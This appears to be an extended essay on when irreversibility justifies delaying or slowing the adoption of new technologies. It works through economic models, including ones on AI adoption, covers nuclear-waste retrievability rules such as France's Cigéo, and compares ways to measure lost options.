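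Sunstein recounts how the judge Richard Posner applied the argument to climate change. Greenhouse gases accumulate and are almost impossible to remove, so modest cuts now buy the option to slow warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein agrees with the conclusion but objects that Posner counts irreversible losses on only one side, since the money companies spend on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Sunstein says the right size for the premium "depends on the details" and offers no formula for it. In the pipes example, those details are the immediate saving, the odds of bad news and the cost of removal.

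The OECD chapter found only a handful of attempts to measure such premiums, which makes the principle less useful. A study of tropical forest in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers asked people how much they would pay for cleaner water immediately, and how much losing the chance to spend a year learning more about the benefits reduced that amount. The reduction was more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. Only 158 people took part, so the figure may not apply well to other places. But it shows that option value can count against an environmental improvement if the improvement is what commits people.

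### Learning that comes too late, too weak or not at all

The city benefits from waiting because the researchers will find the answer without its help. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption of their model. They defend it for wild land, where scientists learn about a plant by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is less secure for technologies such as the pipe lining, because some of their effects might appear only when they are widely used.

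If the city can learn only by doing, it learns nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth nothing, and lining now is worth at least 5, even if nobody can remove the lining. Going ahead is therefore the better choice, although delay was better with the same payoffs when the city could learn from the lab. The city might do better still by lining a single district first, the kind of plan that models of gradual adoption examine.

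Research can also be too unreliable to wait for. In the table, the researchers are always right. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, a city that lines its pipes after a favourable report has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 30, an average gain of 10. Favourable reports come half the time, so waiting is worth 5, the same as lining now. If the research is any less reliable, the city should line its pipes immediately, whether or not the lining is permanent. A regulator who proposes to wait for a study should be able to say how likely the study is to settle the question and when it will be finished.

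### When better science justifies doing less now

Even when research will produce reliable information without any use of the technology, expecting that information does not always justify more caution. Fisher and Hanemann proved their result for a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of the conclusions need modification when people can choose any intermediate level of development.

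In the pipe example, information can strengthen the case for going ahead. Suppose that stripping the pipes costs only 6. Without research, lining now is worth 5 and never lining is worth nothing. With research, lining now is worth 17 and waiting is worth 10, so the advantage of lining now grows from 5 to 7. The research is worth 12 to a city that has already lined its pipes, because it can still strip them in response, and 10 to a city that waited.

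In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether the prospect of learning more later calls for more or less caution today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich apply it in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) to people who consume a substance that may turn out to be toxic. The test plots the change in future welfare from one more unit of consumption today against people's beliefs about the danger.

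Better research spreads these beliefs out. The estimated chance of serious harm might move from 50 per cent to 10 or 90. If the curve is concave, like an arch, its average height at 10 and 90 is lower than its height at 50. An extra unit consumed today then does more expected harm to the future when research is expected, so people should consume less now. They should consume more if the curve is convex, like a bowl.

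Epstein's condition is exact, but in most problems nobody can tell by inspection whether the curve is an arch or a bowl. Gollier and colleagues worked out the answer for harms that build up with exposure, such as those from carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or asbestos in the lungs. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and a fraction of what they consume in the first stays toxic in the second. The damage is proportional to the accumulated total. Scientists report how toxic the substance is before people choose how much to consume in the second period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect this report than if they expect none.

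They found two opposing effects. The first is a wealth effect. People who will later learn more about the substance's safety can use it freely if it proves safe and cut back if it proves dangerous. They can expect to be better off in the future than people who must keep guessing, so they have less reason to make sacrifices today.

The second is the precautionary effect. People who will act on the news do not yet know what it will be, so their future consumption and exposure are harder to predict than if they followed a fixed plan. This added uncertainty gives some people a reason to set more aside, which in this model means consuming less of the substance now.

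How strongly people react to such uncertainty depends on their *prudence*, a term the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990. A prudent person saves more when future income becomes riskier, even if its average stays the same. For example, a prudent freelancer builds up savings because next year's work is uncertain. Prudence differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of the gamble itself and leads homeowners to buy fire insurance.

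Economists calculate absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence from the utility function v(x), the welfare a person gets from consuming an amount x. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues showed that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if P is greater than 2A, because only then does the precautionary effect outweigh the wealth effect.

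Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that people's attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption does not change as they get richer. A single coefficient, γ, then describes their preferences, with A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x. P is therefore greater than 2A exactly when γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, that is, when γ is below 1.

At a coefficient of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and the two effects cancel. At 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, so the wealth effect dominates and the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the substance now.

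Nobody knows whether real societies meet this demanding condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of the coefficient from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high returns on shares would require about 30. They describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible". Comparing P with 2A also determines the direction of the effect only for a certain family of utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with two possible levels of damage. In other cases the direction can depend on the particular risk and research.

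So far the model has let people offset past consumption as much as they like. Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays. This creates the *irreversibility effect* that Arrow and Fisher described. People have a reason to build up less of the stock now because later news might be so bad that they would want to remove some of it and could not. This effect always favours caution, but it is only one of the effects in the model.

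Their simulations show how the effects combine. They varied the strength of the scientific evidence from none at all to a report that would shift even odds of high damage to 70–30 one way or the other:

- With a coefficient of 0.5, the strongest evidence cut initial consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit on removal, and to less than 2 with it.
- With a coefficient of 1, research made no difference until the evidence was strong enough for the limit to matter. Beyond that point, people consumed less.
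- With a coefficient of 2, the irreversibility and precautionary effects opposed each other. With the limit in place, slightly better evidence reduced consumption when the evidence was fairly weak and increased it when the evidence was strong.

When the coefficient is 1, expected research can justify earlier prevention if irreversibility actually limits what people can do later, even though prudence is not greater than twice risk aversion, as the main condition requires. If the coefficient is above 1, irreversibility no longer guarantees that result.

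Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same danger. Their result concerns whether expecting better science is an *additional* reason to restrict it early. Both societies may have good reason to restrict it anyway, so the result doesn't imply that people with a high coefficient should ignore a toxic substance.

The simpler calculation is probably adequate for a city deciding about its pipes. The choice is close to all-or-nothing, and the sums are small compared with everything the residents consume, so their attitudes to risk make little difference. These conditions do not hold for a substance that a whole economy uses in varying amounts. A regulator who wanted to restrict it earlier because research was under way would need either a defensible estimate of risk aversion or evidence that people would soon be unable to reduce the stock fast enough.

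## Does irreversibility justify slower adoption of a new technology?

The city in the pipe example had to line its pipes or wait, but a whole economy can adopt a technology gradually, with farms taking it up while hospitals hold off, and regulators can influence how fast it spreads. Recent economic models of this choice mostly concern artificial intelligence, though the basic algebra would fit other technologies. Two of them consider an uncertain harm from a technology that people may be unable to give up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual and sometimes very slow, while Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that it should often be fast. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

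### If time alone reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. People believe there is a probability μ that the new technology will prove to have widespread harmful uses. If it does, a disaster strikes at a random date, at a rate of λ per year. Every sector that has adopted the technology then wants to switch back, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

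The timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted. This is lab learning, because people learn simply by letting time pass, and each year without a disaster lowers μ. A sector should adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year. Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck. The chance of a disaster this year is μλ. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old technology's output, which a stuck sector gives up permanently. The second is the damage, δ per unit of quality, minus what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus a growth rate, gives the present value of a stream that grows forever.

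Suppose the new technology is 10 per cent better than the old one, so that Q_O is 1, Q_N is 1.1 and α is 1. The damage δ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 3 per cent. People put the chance of harm at 20 per cent, and λ is 0.1, so if a disaster is coming, it arrives after ten years on average.

Adopting now gains 0.1 a year, and the chance of a disaster this year is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. If the sector is stuck after a disaster, the loss is 1/0.03 = 33.3 in old output plus 0.55/0.02 = 27.5 in net damage, or 60.8 in total. Adoption is therefore worthwhile only if 0.1 is greater than 0.02 × η × 60.8, where η is the chance that a disaster leaves the sector stuck, so η must be below 8.2 per cent.

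The threshold is so low partly because the immediate gain is small. If the new technology were 50 per cent better from the start, adoption would be worthwhile at any η up to 35 per cent. If η were zero, the right side would be zero and every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was better, so the whole case for delay in this model comes from irreversibility.

A sector above the threshold should wait only for a time. With the original numbers and an η of 50 per cent, the wait is about eleven and a half years. By then, if no disaster has happened, people put the chance of harm at only 7 per cent, and the new technology is 23 per cent better than the old one. Sectors where a disaster would do more damage should wait longer, so adoption spreads from the safest uses to the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates. In one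 of their examples, where half of all adopters would be stuck with the new technology, full adoption takes about 40 years.

Private firms move too fast because they ignore part of the harm they do to others. In the worked case, a firm that counted damage of 1 instead of 1.5 would adopt at any η up to 15 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could correct this, and that the tax should be higher in sectors where switching back would be harder. If η were 12 per cent, the tax would be 0.066 a year, about two thirds of the firm's immediate gain. They also consider banning the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most harm. For either policy, a regulator needs to know something about the likely damage in each sector, and to set the tax it also needs an estimate of η.

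### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. In the worked case, raising the new technology's growth rate from 3 to 4 per cent leaves this year's gain at 0.1. But ρ − g_N falls from 0.02 to 0.01, which doubles the net damage to a stuck sector from 27.5 to 55. The threshold for η drops from 8.2 to 5.7 per cent.

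The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A better system for writing text, for example, would also write more convincing disinformation. Fast growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and a sector that waits will still receive them.

A technology that improves faster also soon offers a larger gain, which has the opposite effect. In the worked case, with η at 50 per cent, the two effects almost cancel, and the sector waits between eleven and twelve years at either growth rate. If the damage is 5 instead of 1.5, faster growth lengthens the wait from about 23 years to about 24 and a half. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth always reduces adoption after some date, but it can increase adoption before then.

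In their illustration, raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent delays full adoption from about 40 years to almost 60. Most of that difference arises because 3.8 per cent is close to their discount rate of 4 per cent. A permanent annual loss that starts at 1 and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. Few regulators could defend such a precise forecast of growth that continues forever.

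The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Those sectors should adopt more of the technology when it improves faster. A regulator should therefore treat rapid progress as a reason for delay only if there is evidence that the possible damage is large and grows as the technology improves.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans uses a simpler, two-period model of learning by doing. A planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts the technology in the first period. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, with probability μ, does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the planner discovers this after the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely, and discovery is impossible without any use.

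Suppose b is 1, d is 3, the chance of harm is 0.3 and the planner multiplies second-period values by a discount factor β of 0.9. Adoption then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per unit in each period. If people can abandon the technology, the planner's expected total is

x(b − μd) + β[(b − μd) + μx(d − b)] = 0.09 + 0.64x.

The last term in the square brackets is the value of learning. With probability μx the planner finds the harm and drops the technology, which avoids a net loss of d − b. The total rises with x, so everyone should adopt immediately. Immediate adoption is worth 0.73, compared with 0.09 for waiting a period and learning nothing.

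If adoption is permanent, finding the harm saves only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted, which is 1 − x. The total becomes

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x) = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x².

This is greatest when x = 0.64/1.08, or about 59 per cent. The value of learning depends on x(1 − x) because the planner needs some adoption to find the harm and some of the economy left to protect. That product peaks at one half, and the immediate benefit raises the best share a little above that. Adopting the technology in 59 per cent of the economy is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for adopting it everywhere.

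The closed formulas printed in Gans's conference draft don't match its objective function, and give 77 per cent instead of 59. For reversible adoption, the draft's rule is that the planner should go ahead if μ is at most (1 + β)b/(d − βb), but solving the objective gives a denominator of d + βb. With these numbers, that lowers the cut-off from 90 per cent to 49. A regulator who used the printed cut-off would adopt a technology with a 60 per cent chance of harm, at an expected loss. The correction doesn't change Gans's main argument, and the published article, Gans (2025), also concludes that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption.

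To compare the two kinds of learning directly, Gans also puts lab learning into the two-period model. The best first-period adoption with the same numbers is:

| How people learn about the harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot learn | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use | 100% | 59% |
| In a lab that finds a real harm half the time | 100% | 0% |

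As Sunstein's conditions imply, irreversibility makes no difference if nobody can learn. If adoption is reversible, the planner adopts fully in every case, since each unit is worth 0.1 on average and people can still back out. Delay is best only if adoption is hard to undo and information will arrive without adoption.

Learning by doing can even justify permanent adoption of a technology whose expected damage exceeds its benefit. If the chance of harm is 35 per cent, for example, the expected damage is 1.05, which is more than the benefit. A planner who could learn nothing would never adopt the technology, but one who can learn through use should adopt 46 per cent, because the technology may prove safe and then benefit everyone. If the chance of harm is above about 37 per cent, even a planner who can learn should not start.

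Gans also assumes that the chance of spotting a harm rises in proportion to adoption, so that adoption in the last tenth of the economy reveals as much as adoption in the first. In opinion polls, by contrast, the first thousand respondents tell a pollster far more than the tenth thousand. If a trial in 10 per cent of the economy had a 90 per cent chance of revealing a real harm, the trial would be worth 0.54, almost twice as much as the 59 per cent plan. In a 2024 commentary, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption more reversible.

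*An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) supports gradual expansion more generally. It models an investor who cannot withdraw money from a project but learns about its value faster by investing more. The best strategy is to invest gradually, under some conditions on how fast learning speeds up as investment grows.

### How to tell which kind of learning applies

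The two models differ largely in their factual assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. They also say that early adoption might speed up learning and that trials in a few sectors could be worthwhile. Gans accepts that learning in the lab works for drugs, building materials and many other physical products, because they behave in tests much as they do in use.

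Gans doubts that short tests work as well when a technology's effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. Students who get a chatbot might lose motivation at first but later benefit from new ways of studying, and a short trial would miss that benefit.

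A single technology can involve both kinds of learning. Engineers can use a test rig to measure how much of the compound the pipe lining sheds, but not to find out whether water companies will dismiss their pipe-laying crews once lining is common. A regulator should therefore ask, for each harm, how people would discover it.

Investigators could roughly estimate the lab's chance of finding a real harm by listing the harms that people eventually found in earlier pipe coatings and counting how many the tests had caught before wide use. In Gans's irreversible case, if the lab is the only way to learn, waiting is better than adopting everywhere once this chance exceeds 18.5 per cent. If use would also reveal the harm, waiting for the lab is better than the 59 per cent plan once the chance exceeds 35 per cent. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the tests miss most harms. However, an estimate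 from past harms would probably be too high, because it leaves out those that nobody has discovered yet.

Another test is to compare harm in trials of different sizes. If harm per user is the same among 1,000 users as among 100,000, regulators can learn from small trials without exposing everyone. If the harm appears only after most of a market has switched, small trials will miss it. Regulators would then have to look for early signs, such as suppliers of the old technology closing down, or accept that some learning requires wide use.

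The delay before a harm appears also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. If a material causes illness after fifteen years, selling it to more people in the first year does not reveal the harm any sooner. The regulator would learn more safely by following a small group of early users for a long time.

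Delaying a technology does not guarantee that anyone will study it. Acemoglu and Lensman treat learning as free and automatic. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) instead models firms that must choose between pursuing innovation and investing in learning about its harms, while regulators often act only after a product is on the market. A government that delayed a technology to learn about it might have to fund the studies or require firms to conduct them.

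Irreversibility justifies slower adoption of a technology if people would learn enough during the delay to change their decision. If they can learn only by using the technology, irreversibility usually justifies partial adoption, and the best scale may be small if a trial is informative.

### When the firm knows more than the regulator

A planner in these models has the same information as everyone else, but real regulators usually know less than the firms they oversee. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that develops a technology, learns privately about its dangers and wants to develop it further than the regulator would. Development is permanent, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how quickly.

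Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. It combines a fixed entry fee with a hard cap on development, and no extra tax below the cap. If the firm receives bad news and wants to stop before the cap, the regulator would want it to stop too, so a tax that influenced this decision would not help. The cap protects against what they call weak optimism. If the danger is a rare disaster, each quiet year makes the firm slightly more confident, and it may keep going when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Without a hard cap, the worst-case loss can be unlimited.

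Koh and Sanguanmoo later combined learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In that model, the rule with the best worst-case outcome is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand by each date and changes as the regulator learns. When the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule with the best worst-case outcome that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This gives some support to combining the two earlier approaches, since firms can learn from use below the cap while other information arrives over time. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can ever scale the technology back, and they leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them.

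Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more sceptical of limits set in advance. The paper models two competing versions of a technology, where people learn about harm mainly through use and switching is costly once one version leads. Gans finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better than banning a version beforehand, because firms that expect to pay for damage consider the risk when they choose a version. That argument is weaker when the harm is so large that the firm would go bankrupt before paying for it.

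### Reasons to slow down without waiting for news

Rapid adoption can itself cause changes that are hard to reverse, even if everyone already knows what the technology will do. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to automation and need retraining. The total number of displaced workers is fixed, and training places are limited. If workers lose their jobs within a few years, the queue for training grows and some leave the labour force for good.

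In a calibrated simulation, Levy Yeyati compares a technology that takes 14.6 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual use with one that takes 4.4. The faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave permanently from 8 to 26 per cent, and it needs a remaining productivity gain of at least 7.2 per cent to make up for the losses. These results depend on the number of training places. If places are very scarce, many workers leave even during the slow transition, so speeding it up does less additional harm. A government could also respond by adding places, although that takes time.

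A delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models an AI developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. The numbers come largely from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and are not measurements. Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to that research, it would need 17.2 of its 30 months to reduce the danger enough. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no schedule could satisfy both limits.

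Gan also separates the danger of each step to a more capable system from the danger that accumulates while a system is in use. Slowing down doesn't change the danger of each step, but it increases the danger from use because people use each system for longer. A slower path therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless safety research reduces the danger in the meantime.

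## How can the loss of options be measured?

The adoption models assume their most important figures. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a probability η that a sector cannot switch back, and the pipe-lining calculation assumed a removal cost *c*. Before a regulator could use either figure in a rule, someone would have to estimate it for a real technology and update the estimate as the technology spread.

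Some researchers estimate the cost and time of reversing a change. Others count or weigh the futures that people can still reach. A third group measures lock-in through the equipment, contracts and skills that people have built around a technology. These methods can give very different results for the same change.

### The cost and time of going back

Assessors can measure how difficult reversal would be directly, by planning the work and estimating its cost and duration. Repeating the estimate shows how these change over time. The cost of removing the pipe lining, for example, doubled in four years.

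Few technologies come with a plan for their own removal, which makes most such estimates rough. Deep burial of radioactive waste is an exception, partly because the public in several countries did not want to be locked into it. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the OECD, ran a four-year project on the subject with 15 countries. The NEA's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes the ability to change earlier decisions from retrievability, the ability to recover waste after workers have placed it in a repository. The project also produced a retrievability scale with six levels, which the agency explains in a leaflet, *Compréhension internationale des notions de réversibilité des décisions et récupérabilité des déchets*:

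| Level | Where the waste is | What retrieval would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before burial | Routine removal, which the store's design provides for |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell, several hundred metres down | Reversing the steps that put it there |
| 3 | In a backfilled or sealed cell | Preparatory work underground |
| 4 | In a zone with sealed access tunnels | Digging out the tunnels again |
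| 5 | In a closed repository with sealed shafts | New access from the surface, and perhaps new supporting facilities |
| 6 | In the same repository in the far future, after the containers decay | Mining techniques |

Retrieval gets harder and more expensive at each level, but it never becomes impossible. The NEA therefore treats retrievability as a matter of degree. Its estimates of effort include more than digging, because anyone who retrieved a large amount of waste would also need a new licence and a safe place to put the waste, and the work would expose people to radiation.

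The scale also tracks safety, which increases as retrievability falls. A surface store is safe only while guards and maintenance crews look after it, whereas a closed repository relies on rock and seals. Operators therefore want the waste to reach the higher levels, and an alarm that responded to every loss of retrievability would go off each time workers sealed a tunnel on schedule. A regulator needs to know whether the evidence for safety has kept pace with the sealing. The NEA holds that nobody should put waste into a repository that would be unsafe without retrieval.

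The levels form a ranking and have no units. Going from level 2 to level 3 might cost far less than going from 4 to 5, so an average across packages means little. A working repository has packages at several levels at once, so an operator could instead report how many are at each level, with the estimated cost and time to recover them. Some recovery steps have already been tested. Engineers removed rings of clay sealing in a Swedish underground laboratory in 2006, and a French team pulled packages from a model disposal cell in 2008.

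### A legal duty to stay reversible

France has made reversibility a condition of its planned repository, Cigéo, which would hold the country's most dangerous waste in a layer of clay about 500 metres underground. The case file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) reproduces the relevant article of the Environment Code. It defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Its main terms are:

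- The operator, the state agency Andra, must build in stages, keep the design adaptable and be able to recover packages for a period that fits its plans for operation and closure.
- Reviews of reversibility must take place at least every five years.
- All packages must remain easy to retrieve during an initial pilot phase, which must include retrieval tests.
- The licence must set a minimum period of reversibility of at least 100 years.
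- The nuclear safety authority may not license full operation unless the repository guarantees reversibility.
- Only an act of Parliament can authorise final closure.

These terms go well beyond the American duty to report irreversible commitments, because officials must stop at several points and decide whether to continue. But the article sets no maximum cost or time for retrieval, and it doesn't define "easy". The regulator could partly fill that gap by timing the tests in the pilot phase and setting a limit before the next stage.

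The starting date of the 100-year guarantee matters about as much as its length. The Autorité environnementale, the French body that reviews environmental assessments, expects the decree creating the repository in 2028. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for the French Parliament, put the arrival of the first high-level waste at 2080 or later and the end of operations at about 2150. If the licence counted the 100 years from the decree, the guarantee would expire in 2128, at most 48 years after that waste began to arrive.

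Until 2016, Parliament had to pass a law before the government could authorise the repository. As Amblard and Salmon explain, the next law is now due only after the pilot phase, when the operator has already built part of the site. Lawmakers will know more by then, but rejecting the project will be harder.

### Counting the futures still within reach

An estimate of the cost of returning to an earlier state covers only that one option. A city that can never restore its groundwater may still have several good ways to supply water, and a count of reachable futures would include them.

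Suppose the city with the lined pipes could originally draw its future drinking water from five sources: a reservoir, a river, the sea, the city's wells and private wells. The lining then contaminates the groundwater, which rules out both kinds of well. Three of the five futures that were reachable before adoption remain reachable, so the loss is 1 − 3/5, or 40 per cent.

But if both kinds of well were already too salty to drink from, the city has lost nothing of value, and under a sensible measure the loss should be zero. The main objection to counting options is that it ignores their value. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection about freedom of choice in general, and argued that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones.

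Counting has a formal defence. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that it is the only rule that meets three conditions: a person with a single option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is; two options give more freedom than one; and adding the same new option to two sets never changes which set offers more. Sen's example challenges the first condition, and near-duplicates challenge the third. If a planner lists the sea as two sources, a northern and a southern desalination plant, the city goes from six futures to four and the loss falls to 33 per cent, even though only the list has changed.

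The usual reply to the objection is to weight the options. If w is the weight of each future, then

loss = 1 − (sum of w over the futures still reachable) / (sum of w over the futures reachable before).

The result then depends heavily on who sets the weights:

| Judgement | Reservoir | River | Sea | City wells | Private wells | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources matter equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
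| The wells are too salty to drink from | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The city wells matter most | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 70% |

A chemist could determine whether the water is too salty, but that wouldn't settle whether the city wells should have a weight of 6. The firm that sells the lining would probably suggest a lower number than the residents would. Using weights addresses the objection, but it shifts the disagreement to a part of the calculation that fewer people will read.

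Operational researchers have used a compromise that needs less agreement. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed a robustness score that divides the number of *acceptable* outcomes still open after a decision by the number open before it. If the city rejects the sea as too expensive but would accept any of the other four sources, the lining leaves two of those four open, a loss of 50 per cent. People can still disagree about which sources are acceptable, but they don't have to decide whether one is worth six times another.

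### Weighing options by when they would be used

Weights that add up have a further defect, which is that the city doesn't need all its sources at once. An option is valuable in the circumstances where it would be the best one available. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave this idea its standard form. Kreps considered people who choose a menu today and a dish from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. If their choices between menus satisfy certain conditions, they behave as though they valued a menu A by

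V(A) = Σ over s of max u(a, s), taking the best a in A for each s,

where s stands for a possible future state of mind and u for how much a person in that state would value option a.

The same calculation works for other unknowns, such as the weather, with a probability for each state. Suppose the sources would have these values, in millions of dollars a year:

| Source | Normal rainfall (80% likely) | Drought (20% likely) |
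|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 10 | 2 |
| River | 9 | 1 |
| Sea | 4 | 4 |
| City wells | 8 | 8 |
| Private wells | 3 | 3 |

Before adoption, the city would use the reservoir in normal times and its wells in a drought, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. Without the groundwater, it would have to use the sea in a drought, and the total would fall to 8.8, a loss of about 8 per cent instead of 40. Losing the private wells would not lower the total, since they are never the best source. If the chance of drought were 50 per cent instead of 20, losing the groundwater would reduce the total by 22 per cent, so a regulator who used this method would also have to justify its estimate of how likely droughts are.

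Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, avoid most of these judgements by only comparing positions. They call one position more flexible than another if, at every budget, it lets people move to every position the other does and possibly more. The number of options therefore depends on the cost of reversal. If the cost of stripping starts at 12 million dollars and rises by 3 million a year, a city with 15 million to spend can afford to go back at any time in the first year, while a city with 24 million can do so at any time in the first four.

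Their comparison needs no values, but it works only when one set of options contains the other. If lined pipes also let the city bring in water from a distant lake, adoption removes two futures and adds one. Neither set then contains the other, so the method cannot rank them. Most technologies open some options while closing others, so this will happen often.

### Options for people who do not exist yet

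Methods that use preferences are especially hard to apply to long-lived decisions, because the people who will live with them cannot be asked. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, considers what present generations should preserve for later ones. Welfare is a poor guide, since people adapt to what they have. If a project ended the main bird migrations over north-western Europe, later generations might not miss the birds, but Doorn argues that this would not make the loss acceptable. Theories of justice based on resources and on people's real opportunities both suggest preserving a range of choice rather than welfare.

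Doorn's test case is the Northern European Enclosure Dam, a proposal to build two huge barriers, one between France and England and one between Scotland and Norway. They would turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake and protect more than 25 million people from rising seas.

One way to count the options is with a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners draw each flood defence as a line that ends at the sea level where it would fail, and mark the points where a country could switch to another defence. The horizontal axis shows sea level rather than years, so planners don't have to predict how fast the water will rise. Teodoro and colleagues, whose work Doorn discusses, suggest treating the number of options along a pathway as the "currency" to optimise.

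The dam would probably do badly by this measure, because building it rules out most other defences. Doorn points out that the new lake might also create options, such as new livelihoods, which a map of flood defences doesn't show. The method also leaves open how far ahead to look, whether there should be a minimum number of options at every point, and whether all options are equally desirable.

Doorn therefore uses the count only to check whether each generation would still have enough ways to cope with one particular danger. For the wider damage, Doorn turns to the planetary boundaries, nine proposed limits on pressures such as climate change and the loss of living systems. These could limit the harm a protective project may do, although several have already been crossed and there is no common scale for trading one against another.

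This is a sensible division of labour. A rule requiring at least two workable defences to remain available for any sea-level rise up to two metres would be crude, and officials would still have to judge separately whether the dam was a good idea, but they could apply the rule without guessing what people will value in 2150.

Keeping an option open can burden the people it is meant to help. The NEA's full report on its project (2011) notes that a nuclear waste repository kept open to make retrieval easier also leaves later generations with running costs, radiation exposure, a risk of accidents and a need for stable institutions. An assessor who counts the extra option as a benefit of the open repository should subtract these burdens from it.

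### States from which recovery is still possible

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which focuses on how a system moves from one condition to another, something a list of five water sources leaves out. An analyst specifies which conditions are acceptable, how the system changes by itself, and what people can do about it. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting points from which at least one course of action keeps the system in acceptable conditions indefinitely.

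Suppose the groundwater is drinkable up to a concentration of 100 units. The lined pipes add 10 units a year, the compound never breaks down, and the companies would need five years to strip the pipes at a steady pace. Over that time the leakage would fall from 10 units a year to zero, adding 25 units in total. The kernel therefore contains every concentration up to 75. At 80 the water is still drinkable, but it will exceed the limit even if the companies start stripping the pipes immediately.

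If the companies line twice as many pipes without hiring more crews, leakage starts at 20 units a year and removal takes ten years, so stripping the pipes releases another 100 units. The limit falls from 75 to zero, which leaves no room for error, even though the same five water sources are still available on the day the work is finished.

Sophie Martin used this approach in a 2004 study of lakes polluted by phosphorus, and defined a lake's resilience as the inverse of the cost of restoring it. A lake that no available action can restore has an infinite restoration cost and zero resilience. The measure therefore reflects both the cost of restoration and whether it is possible.

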